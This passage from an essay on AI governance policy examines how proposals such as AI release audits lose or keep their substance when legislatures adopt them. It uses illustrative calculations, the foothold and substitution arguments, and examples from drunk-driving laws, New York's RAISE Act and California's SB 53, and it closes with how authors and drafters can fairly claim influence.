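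Lipsey still thinks that economists can find improvements case by case, using theory, evidence and judgment together. He gives the example of advisers who tell a developing country to abolish its "distorting" sugar subsidies. If the United States keeps subsidising its own sugar, the country may lose its industry while the former workers stay unemployed. The advice would be sound if there were no American subsidies. A government that adopts a proposal for AI audits should likewise check whether the proposal's assumptions hold there, such as that there are enough qualified testers.

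### Value compared with the alternative

Even a perfect measure of a law's effect would not show whether adopting it was worthwhile, because that also depends on what would have happened otherwise:

value of the adoption = effect of the adopted version − expected effect of the alternative

Suppose the full proposal for release audits would be worth 100 compared with having no law, and the legislature passes an altered version with a fidelity of 0.6. The altered law might be worth only 50, rather than the 60 you get by multiplying the two numbers, because the missing components would have made the others work better. If the legislature had rejected the altered version, the full proposal might also have passed instead.

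| Situation | Effect of altered law | Expected effect of alternative | Value of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proposal had a 20% chance | 50 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 30 |
| Full proposal had a 60% chance | 50 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | −10 |
| Full proposal had a 20% chance, and the altered law creates false assurance | 10 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | −10 |

The fidelity is 0.6 in every row. The law's effect is also the same in the first two rows, so the difference between them comes entirely from what the legislature would have done instead. The fidelity score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the law is a success for its supporters.

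These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. The alternative is especially hard to estimate because nobody can observe the law that did not pass. But campaigners who accept or oppose a compromise are already guessing at the alternative, and writing down their guess lets others dispute it.

### Foothold or substitute

The example leaves out what may happen after the altered law passes. Supporters of a weak rule often make the *foothold argument*, that a legislature can strengthen the rule later. By then officials have experience with the subject, companies have compliance staff, and opponents may have found the rule less harmful than they feared. Acharya similarly suggests that resistance to localized ideas may weaken as people become familiar with them, and that deeper change may follow, though he stresses that it may not.

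Opponents make the *substitution argument*, that the weak rule takes the place of a strong one. Voters and legislators believe they have dealt with the problem and move on, and companies can point to the existing rule whenever anyone proposes a better one.

Both arguments can be added to the calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the full proposal passes if the legislature rejects the altered one, and *q* the chance that the legislature later upgrades the altered law to the full proposal. If the altered law is worth 50 and delays do not matter, passing it is better when

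50 + 50*q* > 100*p*, or *q* > 2*p* − 1

If the full proposal has a 60% chance of passing (*p*), the altered law is worth passing only if its chance of a later upgrade (*q*) is above 20%. If *p* is below 50%, the altered law is worth passing even if nobody ever improves it. False assurance changes this result by reducing the law's effect. If the law is worth only 10, the condition becomes 10 + 90*q* > 100*p*. Then, even if the full proposal has only a 20% chance, the altered law is worth passing only if *q* is above about 11%.

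American laws against drunk driving are a fairly good example of gradual strengthening. *Diffusion of Impaired Driving Laws Among U.S. States* (2015) tracked seven kinds of evidence-based law from 1980 to 2010 and found a strong trend towards states having more of them. *Policy Reinvention in the Diffusion of American State Public Health Laws* (Yu, 2015) proposed that policies become more comprehensive when evidence shows that early adopters succeeded. *Lobbying, learning and policy reinvention* (Yu, Jennings and Butler, 2020) reports that learning from successful policies can lead states to adopt more comprehensive ones, but that this depends on lobbying by interest groups.

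This history shows that modest early laws need not prevent stricter ones, but the early laws may not have caused the later ones, since public anger about drunk driving could have produced both. Researchers also disagree about whether policies usually become more or less comprehensive as they spread. Some of the earlier studies that Hansen and colleagues review found that policies became more comprehensive because later states learned from earlier ones. Another predicted the opposite, because states that adopt late tend to be less willing to depart from the status quo.

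Even if learning explains the drunk-driving laws, learning may work less well for laws on advanced AI. Crashes are common enough for a state to see within a few years whether a law has reduced them. A law meant to prevent a rare catastrophe can look successful for years even if it does nothing, so legislators may never get the evidence that would persuade them to strengthen it.

New York's RAISE Act is a recent example of substitution. California enacted the weaker SB 53 in September 2025, giving New York a ready-made alternative, and in March 2026 New York dropped several of its act's stricter provisions to follow California's law. Without SB 53, Governor Hochul might have demanded other concessions or vetoed the act, so it is uncertain how much protection New York lost because of it. It is also too early to know whether either state will strengthen its law.

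The text of a law can help show which argument applies. The annual review of definitions under SB 53 gives reformers a regular chance to strengthen the law. A federal law that overrides state laws, as Anthropic's draft bill would, prevents states from trying stricter rules and learning from one another, which is how drunk-driving rules spread. A weak law that has a review clause and leaves states free to go further is therefore more likely to lead to stronger rules than an equally weak law that overrides them.

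### Fidelity and reach

Authors also have some control over how their ideas spread. Vaughan (2017) discusses this in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes doing as much good as possible with limited resources. Vaughan compares some ways of spreading ideas to the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line until it is unrecognisable. A method's fidelity depends on how many ideas it can convey, how deeply it can explore them, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and how much feedback people get. Long conversations do well on all four counts, while heated political arguments on Twitter fail on every one.

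Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. Philosophers had written about it at length, with many qualifications, but newspapers reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." More people heard of the idea, but some disliked the crude version and may have been harder to persuade afterwards. The Centre for Effective Altruism therefore became sceptical of mass media and preferred methods such as conferences.

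A later post on the same forum accepts most of the model but objects to using it as a reason to stay off social media. It argues that if the people who understand an idea best say nothing there, others will describe it for them, often badly. The post's author, who had trained more than 500 activists, compares this to meeting people who have already met an "almost you". On this view, a brief and imperfect explanation from the idea's original authors can increase fidelity because it competes with worse ones.

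Vaughan has since said that the model neglected differences in risk. Some misunderstandings do little damage, and the general idea of giving to effective charities seemed safe to spread widely. This amendment is sensible because wider adoption multiplies an altered idea's effects, good or bad. If ten governments adopt a version worth 30 to each, the total is 300, compared with 200 if only two adopt a perfect version worth 100 to each. But if the altered version is worth −10 to each, ten adoptions bring the total to −100.

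Health care has a similar trade-off. *Beyond pilotitis*, on digital health programmes in China and Uganda, cites evidence that centralised systems were better at keeping new practices as designed but worse at engaging the people who had to use them, partly because those people could change so little.

Ideas also change in ways their authors do not choose. Aird (2020), in *Memetic downside risks*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes the harm that can result as ideas spread, change and compete for attention. Aird expects ideas to evolve in four directions:

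- *Simplicity:* People remember and repeat a simple version more easily. The threshold of 10^26 operations travelled much further than the list of its weaknesses in the 2023 paper on frontier AI.
- *Salience:* Striking versions attract attention. Aird imagines a researcher's careful warning about AI turning into a newspaper story about extinction within 20 years, with a picture of the Terminator.
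- *Usefulness:* People keep and pass on what helps them achieve their goals. This is usually good, but a version that helps a developer avoid scrutiny is useful to the developer.
- *Perceived usefulness:* A version that promises more than it can deliver may beat an honest one. "This audit proves the model is safe" is more attractive to a minister than "this audit found no danger in the areas we tested".

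Ideas can also drift at random, as in the whispering game. Aird acknowledges that much of this account is speculative, and it does not show which pressure will be strongest in a given case. But it gives authors a practical reason to include essential components in the short version of a proposal. For example, if the power to stop a release appears only on page 40, most people who repeat the idea will leave it out.

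### What the authors can claim

Authors who want credit for an adoption should claim the difference they made, which may be much smaller or larger than one would infer from the fidelity score. They should also distinguish their effect on a policy's vocabulary from their effect on what it requires.

If a government takes only the label, those who proposed the idea can say that they introduced or popularised a term, but not that the government adopted their idea. If a ministry called a questionnaire a "release audit", the institute could fairly tell its funders that the ministry had used its term for a different policy. It would also have good reason to say this publicly, since its silence could make the questionnaire seem more credible than it was. If the name helped the ministry prevent a real audit law, the institute's influence may have been harmful.

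A policy can contain the substance of a proposal without using its label. Claiming that the proposal influenced the policy requires evidence of a connection, since other people may have had the same idea. RAND has a strong case with the EU's code of practice, because earlier drafts named RAND and the final version borrows its wording. The case is weaker when a law merely uses the same round number as a paper, as with 10^26. Even where the connection is clear, the proposal made little difference if the drafters would otherwise have found an equally good one elsewhere.

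Authors who helped write the altered text have a stronger claim to influence, but they share responsibility for what it omits, although a drafter may have argued against a change and lost. This applies to Markus Anderljung, who helped draft the EU code, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy.

A fair judgment of a drafter's work compares the final text with the one that would have emerged without them. If they turned a law worth −10 into one worth 30, they contributed 40, even if the result was far from their own proposal. If they gave up an essential component that the other drafters would have kept, their contribution may be negative. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened unless the drafters keep a record of who proposed each change and why.

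Several people can each be necessary for the same result. Suppose a law worth 30 needed both the institute's paper and a senator's support to pass. The institute and the senator can each truthfully say that the law would not exist without them, and each made a difference of 30. A funder who supported both and added up their reports would count 60, twice the law's value.
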